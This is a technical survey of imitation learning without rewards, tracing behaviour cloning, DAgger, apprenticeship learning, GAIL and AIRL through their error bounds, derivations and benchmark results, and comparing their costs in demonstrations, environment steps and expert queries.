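# Imitation learning without rewards: adversarial and non-adversarial methods and what each costs in data

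## Copying an expert without a reward signal, 1988 to 2011

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent to act like an expert, using recordings of the expert at work. Engineers have applied it to cars, robots, helicopters and video games, and it can also help explain how language models learn to write. It developed alongside reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number at each step that measures how well it is doing. Imitation learning uses no reward, usually because people often find a task easier to perform than to score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. They could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down exactly how much weight a good driver gives to following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance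 from pedestrians.

### The setting and its three costs

Most of this work models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The environment then moves it to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. A run lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon. A demonstration is a record of the states and actions in one run of the expert, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. A rollout is a run of the learner's policy.

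There is a reward function $r(s,a)$, with values assumed to lie between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects in a run. The imitation gap, $J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)$, is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this definition does not require the expert to be optimal, so a gap of zero means only that the learner's expected return equals the expert's.

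Any guarantee has to hold whatever the hidden reward turns out to be. What makes such guarantees possible is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair in a run:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a\mid\pi),\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function of this kind, so a learner can try to match the expert's occupancy measure without knowing the reward. Agreement on actions alone is weaker, because a learner may pick the expert's action in 99.9% of the states that the expert visits and still spend most of its own run in other states.

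Learning from an expert can use up three resources. Demonstrations take the expert's time before training starts. Environment steps are the steps the learner takes in its own rollouts during training, and their total is the interaction cost. On a simulator these steps take computing time, and on a robot they take hours and cause wear and sometimes breakage. An expert query is a request to the expert for the right action in a state the learner has reached, so a person or program that knows the task has to be available during training.

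"Sample-efficient" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether a sample is a demonstration or an environment step. One method might learn from 5 demonstrations and 3 million environment steps, and another from 500 demonstrations and no environment steps. Both could accurately be called sample-efficient. The first would be attractive for learning a surgeon's hand movements because it needs few demonstrations, and the second for a robot that breaks when it falls because it needs no rollouts.

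### ALVINN and behaviour cloning

Histories of the field usually begin with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1988. It steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and an 8 by 32 laser range-finder image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and indicated a steering direction on a row of 45 output units that ran from sharp left to sharp right. After 40 passes over 1,200 training images, it came within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time on new simulated images. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood on campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional vision program had driven the same course at twice the speed on a more powerful computer, but it had taken many months to develop and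 tune, while the network took half an hour to train.

The 1988 version of ALVINN was trained on data from a road simulator, although later accounts often describe it as copying a human driver. The simulator supplied each image along with the correct answer, which was the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. It showed the road from many positions and angles, so the training set included many cases where the van was off centre and the correct answer led back. A competent human driver supplies few such cases. Before he had a human-trained system, Pomerleau warned that a network learning from live driving would also need examples of recovering from mistakes.

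By 1990, ALVINN could learn to drive by watching a person. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training techniques that let it do so in under five minutes. These techniques went beyond plain copying. In the survey *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015), who later helped work out the theory, lists synthetic data, continual retraining and an emphasis on hard examples among Pomerleau's remedies, and judges that they worked.

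Without such remedies the method is behaviour cloning (BC), which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the state is the input and the expert's action is the label. The standard version minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions,

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i),$$

where $i$ counts demonstrations, $h$ counts steps, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the learner can represent. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1 at that step. One that gives it a probability of 0.01 incurs 4.6. For steering angles and other continuous actions, a bell curve of fixed width turns the same loss into squared error. The theory of the period mostly used a cruder loss that just counts disagreements, and this choice of loss comes up again in the later history of the subject.

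In the currency of the three costs, cloning is as frugal as a method can be. It uses demonstrations and nothing else.

### Why small errors might grow

Supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A cloned policy violates this assumption because its own actions affect which states it sees next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much worse than the expert such a policy can perform, with a bound that grows with the square of the horizon.

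The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Take an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action at step $t$, measured in the states that the *expert* visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these numbers over the run. Now imagine expert and learner starting from the same state, with the environment's random draws the same for both. As long as their actions agree, they pass through the same states and earn the same reward. The probability that they have disagreed at least once by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$, since the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances (the union bound). After the first disagreement, assume the worst, namely that the expert earns 1 at every remaining step and the learner earns 0.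 The expected loss at step $t$ is then no more than the probability of an earlier disagreement, and adding up over the run gives

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\,(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}H\varepsilon\;=\;H^2\varepsilon .$$

If the $H$ predictions were unrelated, the expected number of mistakes would be $H\varepsilon$. The extra factor of $H$ arises because one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step.

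Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, reached similar results at the same time with a similar union-bound argument, and they allowed for experts who act at random. For an arbitrary expert their bound on the loss is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the error rate must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound. For an optimal expert they proved a bound proportional to $\varepsilon H^3$. A classifier's error rate can greatly overstate the loss, as in their example of an optimal expert who tosses a coin between two actions in every state. A deterministic learner can predict this expert correctly at most half the time, but it loses nothing by always choosing one of the two actions, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions.

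The $H^2\varepsilon$ bound is the best possible without further assumptions. Suppose that all of the learner's error falls on the first step, with probability $H\varepsilon$, and that a wrong first step forfeits the whole run. The expected loss is then $H\varepsilon\times H = H^2\varepsilon$. Matti Kääriäinen gave an older example, in which a learner predicts a sequence from its own previous output. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quote his formula for the expected number of mistakes in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. At an error rate of 0.001 and a length of 1,000, the formula gives about 284 mistakes, compared with one if the predictions were independent.

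If the learner has $N$ demonstrations and picks from a finite set of $|\Pi|$ policies that includes the expert's, the error rate $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\log|\Pi|/N$, and the bound on the imitation gap becomes $H^2\log|\Pi|/N$, up to constants. By this bound, a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues revised this conclusion in 2024 for cloning with the log loss.

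### A run of a thousand steps

To illustrate the bound, suppose $H=1000$, the expert earns 1 at every step, and the cloned policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step. The chance of a run with no error is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%, so about 63% of runs contain at least one error, even though 99.9% accuracy would be excellent in most applications of supervised learning.

The amount of reward lost to an error depends on the task. If an error ends all further reward, as when a car leaves a mountain road, the learner receives reward at step $t$ only if it has made no error so far, which has probability $0.999^t$. These probabilities sum to about 632 over the run, so the learner loses the reward from about 368 of the 1,000 steps on average. If the learner instead recovers at once, each error loses the reward from only one step, and the average loss is $1000\times0.001$, or 1 step.

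So the same classifier, with the same error rate, loses 368 steps in one task and 1 in the other. The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ equals 1,000 in both, which is the entire return, so it is uninformative here. When errors are rarer, the loss in the unforgiving task grows almost quadratically with the horizon, as the bound does. At an error rate of 0.0001, doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raises the average loss from about 48 steps to about 187, nearly four times as much.

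### DAgger and the price of asking

The natural remedy for a learner that reaches states absent from the demonstrations is to collect data in those states. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two ways of doing this, both of which gradually hand control from the expert to the learned policy. One of them, forward training, learns a separate policy for every step. The learner controls the first $k-1$ steps, then the expert takes over, and the expert's action at step $k$ becomes the training data for policy $k$. Each policy is therefore used in the kind of states it was trained on. However, a task with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and all of them must be trained before the learner can complete a run.

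DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues presented at a conference in 2011, keeps the idea and uses a single policy:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

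In the simplest version, the expert's answers are added to the data set but do not affect the current run. If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the expert's answers do not correct it, but the data set then includes examples of how to steer back. An optional setting lets the expert take control for a fraction of the steps. This helps early on, when a poor policy would otherwise fill the data with states that a better one never visits.

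A second short derivation explains why this should help. Take a run that the learner controls throughout. Hand the last step to the expert, then the last two, and continue until the expert controls the whole run. Each handover changes the expected return only if learner and expert would disagree at that step. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the average rate of disagreement in the states that the *learner* reaches, and let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The $H$ handovers together change the return by no more than

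$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;u\,H\,\varepsilon .$$

The bound depends on $u$, which later papers call recoverability. In the forgiving version of the thousand-step example, $u$ is 1 and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the unforgiving version, $u$ can be as large as 1,000 and the bound is no better than the one for cloning, because no instruction will get the car back on the road once it is at the bottom of the ravine. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that many tasks are more forgiving, because an expert who takes over after a mistake is often back in familiar states within a few steps.

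The guarantee also depends on $\varepsilon$, the error that the best available policy achieves on the pooled data, which includes all the odd states that earlier policies reached. According to Bagnell, either the pooled problem becomes too hard for the learner to fit, or some policy along the way imitates the expert well.

The experiments used video games, including Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A linear controller steered from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and a human gave the correct joystick position for each image. One lap yielded about 1,000 labelled images, and DAgger collected one lap per round for 20 rounds. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds, or roughly 5,000 labels, and never fell after 15 rounds, or roughly 15,000. With the same number of labels, a cloned controller fell three or four times a lap by Bagnell's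 count, and more demonstrations did not help because good laps look much alike. Bagnell also rules out overfitting and an overly simple controller as causes, since the cloned controller predicted held-out steering data nearly as well as its training data, and DAgger succeeded with the same kind of linear controller.

The same pattern appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the cause of the failure was easier to see. The cloned Mario tended to get stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations contained no examples of Mario standing against one. DAgger's policies did reach that position, the expert labeled it "jump", and the policies learned to get out. They covered about 3,000 units of stages that average 4,200 to 4,300. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it supplied 5,000 labels per round, or 100,000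 over 20 rounds. Few human experts would supply that many. On a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, earlier predictions affected the input only through the previously predicted letter, and DAgger's advantage was smaller. It got 85.5% of characters right, against 83.6% for ordinary supervised training.

DAgger thus uses all three resources: some initial demonstrations, environment steps in every round, and an expert query for every state added to the data. The proof also requires more rounds than the game experiments did. The required number grows roughly with $uH$, or with $(uH)^2$ when each round contains only a few rollouts.

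### Apprenticeship learning and the worst possible reward

A different answer had been in print since 2004, and it needs no expert at the learner's elbow. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. In their driving example the features recorded which lane the car was in and how close the nearest car was. Only the weights $w$ are unknown. They then defined the feature expectations of a policy,

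$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big],$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less and sets an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$. The return of a policy is simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Feature expectations are a coarse summary of the occupancy measure, with $k$ numbers in place of one for every state-action pair. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then its return lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, including the true one that nobody knows.

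The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in its collection by the widest margin. Then it solves the RL problem with the reward those weights define and adds the new policy to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above $\epsilon$. A mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert.

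The search for weights is the same computation that trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the two groups are the expert and all the learner's earlier policies. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an online essay, describes the method as training a classifier to tell the expert from every policy so far, then searching for a policy whose behaviour the classifier will label as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng called the weights a reward, but noted that the algorithm may not recover the expert's real reward and does not have to.

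They tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried reward. With a handful of demonstrations, it came close to the expert's return. A baseline that copied the expert's action in states it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. The comparison favours the new method, which was given the features that might matter and an exact solver for the grid, while the baseline could not generalise from the states it had seen to the rest of the more than 16,000 cells. In a driving simulator, the method learned five styles, from courteous to deliberately crashing into other cars, each from two minutes of demonstration. This result is more persuasive because the learner had to generalise to new traffic, but it relied partly on visual judgement, since the algorithm ran for 30 iterations and a person chose the final policy by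 inspection.

On demonstrations the guarantee has an interesting shape. It is enough to have

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

for the result to hold with probability $1-\delta$. The largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ is just the permitted gap as a fraction of that maximum, and for a given fraction a longer horizon adds nothing to the number of demonstrations. Cloning's quadratic bound has no such property. In exchange, halving the permitted gap quadruples the demonstrations here and only doubles them in the bound for cloning. The formula is also very cautious. With 64 features, 95% confidence and a permitted gap of a tenth of the maximum, it comes to about 100,000 demonstrations.

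In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, rewrote the problem as a game between two players with opposite aims. The apprentice chooses a policy $\psi$, possibly a mixture, and an opponent chooses the reward weights that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert:

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\;\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,\big].$$

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, but not by how much. Under von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value $v^*$ is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent first fixes a reward, the apprentice can choose a policy at least as good as the expert's, so $v^*$ cannot be negative. The apprentice can therefore do at least as well as the expert under the worst reward in the class. If some policy beats the expert on every feature,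 $v^*$ is positive and the solution outperforms the expert, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method would match the expert's feature expectations and reproduce its faults.

The algorithm that solves the game keeps one weight per feature. In each round it computes a good policy for the current weights, compares that policy with the expert on each feature, and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy does comparatively badly. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$ instead of $k\ln k$. The number of demonstrations also no longer grows with the factor $k$, although Syed and Schapire believed that a better analysis would remove this factor from the older method too. Later papers use both methods as baselines, and call the older one FEM (feature expectation matching) and the newer one GTAL (game-theoretic apprenticeship learning).

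This method already had the full adversarial structure nine years before GAIL used neural networks for both sides. One side looks for the reward that most separates the learner from the expert, and the other changes the policy until no reward in the class separates them by much. Feature expectations are computed from the learner's own runs, so they reflect the states it actually reaches. This lets the method deal with drift without querying the expert.

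These methods require solving a complete RL problem in every round. Abbeel and Ng could compute the solutions because they had a model of the environment. Without a model, the learner has to find each new policy by trial and error, so the amount of interaction is multiplied by the number of rounds. Syed and Schapire themselves pointed out in their later paper on classification that demonstrations, especially good ones, should make a problem easier than RL, whereas these methods made it harder.

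### Cheap but fragile

After 2011, the standard view of behaviour cloning was that it needs few resources but fails easily. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes cloning as simple and theoretically sound, but notes that small inaccuracies compound until the learner is in situations quite unlike its training data. Bagnell concluded that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". On this view, reliable imitation requires rollouts, an expert who can be queried repeatedly, or both.

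The support for this view was narrower than its popularity suggests. The quadratic bound assumes the worst task and the worst placement of errors, and the thousand-step example shows how far below the bound the error can be on a forgiving task. The best-known experiments used linear controllers in two video games. Bagnell also thought it generally far too strict to assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. That assumption has turned out to matter a good deal, since *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still finds compounding errors and a need for interaction when the assumption fails.

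## Adversarial imitation with GAIL and AIRL, 2016 to 2019

The apprenticeship methods depended on hand-chosen features and a complete RL solution in every round. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced the weighted features with a neural network and each full RL solution with one small policy improvement. The approach comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real photographs.

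Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They proved that, with no restriction on the reward function, inferring a reward and then running reinforcement learning on it produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The learner can therefore skip inferring the reward and try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

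Exact matching is the wrong target with a finite set of demonstrations, though, because in a large state space the demonstrations omit almost every state-action pair, and exact matching would bar the learner from all of the omitted pairs. FEM and GTAL avoid this by considering only rewards that are weighted sums of features, but they fail when no such reward explains the expert's behaviour. GAIL allows any reward function but penalises some more than others, using the demonstrations to set the penalty. With Ho and Ermon's penalty, finding the reward amounts to training a classifier.

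### One round of GAIL

The classifier, called the discriminator, takes a state-action pair and outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that the pair came from the expert. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs that it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator with a gradient step that raises $D$ on pairs from the demonstrations and lowers it on pairs from the rollouts.
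3. Give each pair in the rollouts the reward $-\ln(1-D(s,a))$, which rises with $D$.
4. Adjust the policy with one policy-gradient step on these rewards, and go back to step 1 for new rollouts.

The policy-gradient step moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average total reward from that pair onwards. Actions with a high $Q$ become more probable relative to the others. Ho and Ermon used an algorithm called trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one step, because the estimates of $Q$ are noisy.

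Because $Q$ includes later rewards, GAIL can correct drift without querying the expert. An action may look like the expert's but lead to states the expert never visits. The discriminator then gives low rewards at the following steps, which lower the $Q$ of that action. The behaviour cloning loss scores each action by itself, so it does not account for where the action leads.

Ho and Ermon's original paper defines $D$ the opposite way, as the probability that a pair came from the *learner*, and the policy minimises a cost of $\ln D$. Swapping $D$ and $1-D$ turns that cost into the reward in step 3. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note this reversal in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and, like most later work, use $D$ for the probability that the pair came from the expert.

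### The optimal discriminator and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

Divide each occupancy measure by the horizon $H$, so that it gives the share of steps spent at each pair and adds up to 1. Call these frequencies $p_E$ for the expert and $p_\pi$ for the learner. The discriminator's training objective is

$$\sum_{s,a}\big[\,p_E(s,a)\ln D(s,a)+p_\pi(s,a)\ln(1-D(s,a))\,\big].$$

If the discriminator is flexible enough to take any value at each pair, the best value at one pair does not depend on the others. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $p_E/D-p_\pi/(1-D)$, and it equals zero at

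$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Now put $D^*$ back into the objective and write $m=(p_E+p_\pi)/2$ for the average of the two distributions:

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[p_E\ln\frac{p_E}{2m}+p_\pi\ln\frac{p_\pi}{2m}\Big]=-\ln 4+\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,m)=-\ln 4+2\,D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_E,p_\pi).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\ln(p/q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the mean of the two KL terms (Ho and Ermon define it as their sum). It runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the derivation in this form.

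The discriminator maximises an objective whose peak value measures the divergence between the two occupancy measures, and the policy then reduces that value. When the discriminator is at its optimum, a small change in the policy changes the objective only by changing how often each pair is visited, and each visit contributes $\ln(1-D)$. A small step that increases the expected total of $-\ln(1-D)$ therefore reduces the divergence. GAIL gives the discriminator just one gradient step per round, so in practice this holds only approximately.

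### A worked example

Suppose a task has three state-action pairs. The last column gives the reward that AIRL, published a year after GAIL, derives from the same discriminator.

| Pair | Expert frequency | Learner frequency | $D$ | GAIL reward, $-\ln(1-D)$ | AIRL reward, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.10 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

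The learner visits A too rarely and B too often, and both rewards are higher at A. The expert's and learner's visit frequencies at A are swapped at B, so GAIL's reward falls from 1.39 at A to 0.29 at B, while AIRL's goes from positive to negative without changing size. GAIL's reward is never negative, which favours longer runs whether or not they resemble the expert's. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in this example is 0.05.

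These rewards are valid only for the current policy. A learner that treated them as fixed would spend all its time at A, where the reward is highest. If its frequency there rose to 0.9, a retrained discriminator would give A a $D$ of 0.25 and a reward of 0.29. GAIL therefore alternates small updates to the policy and the discriminator instead of fully solving the RL problem for any one discriminator.

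The frequencies also limit the imitation gap. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=H\sum_{s,a}(p_E-p_\pi)\,r\;\le\;\frac{H}{2}\sum_{s,a}|p_E-p_\pi| .$$

In the example the right-hand side is $0.2H$, or 200 over a run of 1,000 steps. A hidden reward of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere would produce exactly that gap. The bound grows linearly with the horizon, while the classical bound for cloning grows with its square. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) give the same pair of bounds with discounting and extend them to several agents. The comparison makes occupancy matching look slightly better than it is, because the two bounds depend on different errors. A cloned policy's error can be measured from demonstrations alone, while GAIL has to run the learner to find out which state-action pairs it visits.

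### GAIL's results

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, an arm reaches for a target, and in the other five, a body learns to move forward. These bodies range from the one-legged Hopper to a humanoid with 376 state variables. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true reward. Each demonstration was a subsampled trajectory with about 50 state-action pairs. Later papers that follow this protocol keep every 20th pair of a run, which reduces 1,000 steps to 50 pairs.

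All the methods trained policies with two hidden layers of 100 units each. FEM and GTAL, which Ho and colleagues had adapted to neural-network policies, used the same number of environment steps as GAIL. Behaviour cloning used no environment steps and trained on 70% of the pairs until its error on the other 30% stopped falling.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | BC | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
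| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Walker | 25 | 6,717 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
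| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not given | not given | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | not given | not given | −8.3 |

With four demonstrations, or about 200 state-action pairs, GAIL matched the experts on HalfCheetah and Hopper. With the same data, behavioral cloning did worse on HalfCheetah than random actions, which score −282. With 25 demonstrations, cloning reached 95% of the expert's score on Hopper and 83% on HalfCheetah. The two older apprenticeship methods did well on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant.

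On Reacher, by contrast, cloning did much better with four demonstrations, scoring −11 while GAIL averaged −67, worse than a random policy's −43. Adding a bonus for varied actions raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's. With 11 demonstrations the two methods were about level, and with 18 cloning was slightly ahead again. A plausible reason is that a run lasts only 50 steps, so mistakes have little time to compound.

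Some of the smaller differences deserve less weight. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the other methods on the three classic tasks, but in their own results FEM was slightly ahead in three of the four mountain-car comparisons. They averaged over seven trained policies on the classic tasks and Reacher, while the scores for the walking bodies come from repeated runs without that averaging. This may explain why the cloned Walker scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and only 1,264 with 18. GAIL's lead with four demonstrations is too large and consistent to be explained by such noise, although subsampling may have made the cloning baseline look weaker than necessary.

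### What the rollouts cost

GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed by using more environment steps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, put its requirement at about 3 million steps on MuJoCo's walking tasks. At 20 environment steps a second, a robot would need to move continuously for about 42 hours, and with a policy that starts out random, it would fall repeatedly during many of those hours.

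Ho and Ermon themselves used more steps, training each policy for 500 rounds of 50,000 steps on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and for three times as many steps on Humanoid. The 25 million steps per policy on the first four tasks equal 25,000 full-length runs, though the learner may have had only four demonstrations. At 20 steps a second, 25 million steps take about two weeks, and Humanoid's 75 million take about six. The policies may have reached the expert's level before training ended.

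GAIL needs many environment steps because it is on-policy. The policy gradient requires state-action pairs from the current policy, so the learner collects a new batch in every round and discards the old one. Ho and Ermon acknowledged this, and reported that GAIL needed about as many steps as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. GAIL therefore removed the work of writing a reward function without reducing the number of environment steps compared with ordinary RL.

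### AIRL and the search for a reusable reward

GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward function. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert and outputs 0.5 everywhere. Before that point, its output depends on the current policy. This is a drawback when transferring a skill to a different robot or a changed building, where the goal is the same but the old actions no longer work.

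Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to recover such a goal. Their method, AIRL, keeps GAIL's alternation between discriminator and policy but gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)} .$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $f$ is a learned function, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the current policy's own probability for the action, which the algorithm fills in. The policy's reward is the log-odds of "expert", and the structure makes it simple:

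$$\ln D-\ln(1-D)=f(s,a,s')-\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

The policy therefore maximises $f$ plus a bonus for unpredictable actions. Because the formula for $D$ already includes the policy's action probabilities, $f$ can represent something that doesn't change with the policy. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, $D$ is one half, which requires $e^f=\pi_E(a\mid s)$, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. AIRL models the expert as choosing better actions exponentially more often. Under that model, this logarithm is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value.

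An advantage is still not a transferable reward, because it mixes the immediate reward with the value of where the action leads. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state task. From the start state, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ to state B, and from either one the agent returns to the start. Leaving A gives a reward of +1 and leaving B gives −1, so the best policy always chooses $a$. If the agent instead receives the +1 for choosing $a$ and the −1 for choosing $b$, the best policy stays the same, so the expert's behaviour cannot reveal which reward is the true one. But if the task changes so that $a$ leads to B, an agent with the altered reward still chooses $a$ and receives −1 under the true reward each time it leaves B.

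Moving reward around in this way is called shaping. In general it adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state, and over a run these additions largely cancel. AIRL gives them a place of their own by splitting $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The function $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping and leave the reward in $g$. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under conditions that Kang restates precisely. The true reward and $g$ must both depend only on the state, and each action must have a single certain outcome. The possible transitions must link all the states together, and training must reach an exact equilibrium. Kang shows that the ambiguity can return if any of these conditions fails. Few practical tasks are likely to meet them all, so the theorem supports the design of $f$ more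 than it supports any particular reward that AIRL learns.

The transfer experiments partly support the design. In small random tasks with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when $g$ depended only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the learned reward was nearly useless after the transitions changed. In a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The hardest test disabled and shrank two legs of the four-legged Ant. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130, while GAIL's old policy scored −59 on the altered body. AIRL's score was less than half the 316 achieved by training on the true reward.

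At imitation alone, the two methods were nearly equal. With 50 demonstrations, GAIL scored 1,359 on Ant and AIRL 1,239, while on HalfCheetah GAIL scored 1,643 and AIRL 1,840. These AIRL scores are for the version with an unrestricted reward. Making $g$ depend only on states, which transfer requires, cut the HalfCheetah score to 892.

Later researchers mostly kept AIRL's log-odds reward and dropped the rest. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices, found that the $\ln\pi$ term in the discriminator significantly hurt performance. The log-odds reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's reward worked best with human demonstrations. Researchers have disputed whether AIRL is truly adversarial.

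### Why matching states might help

By 2019, adversarial methods had far outperformed cloning in experiments with few demonstrations, but the experiments had not shown why. Both approaches recover the expert's policy when data is unlimited. To look for the reason, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) described each method as minimising a divergence in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*.

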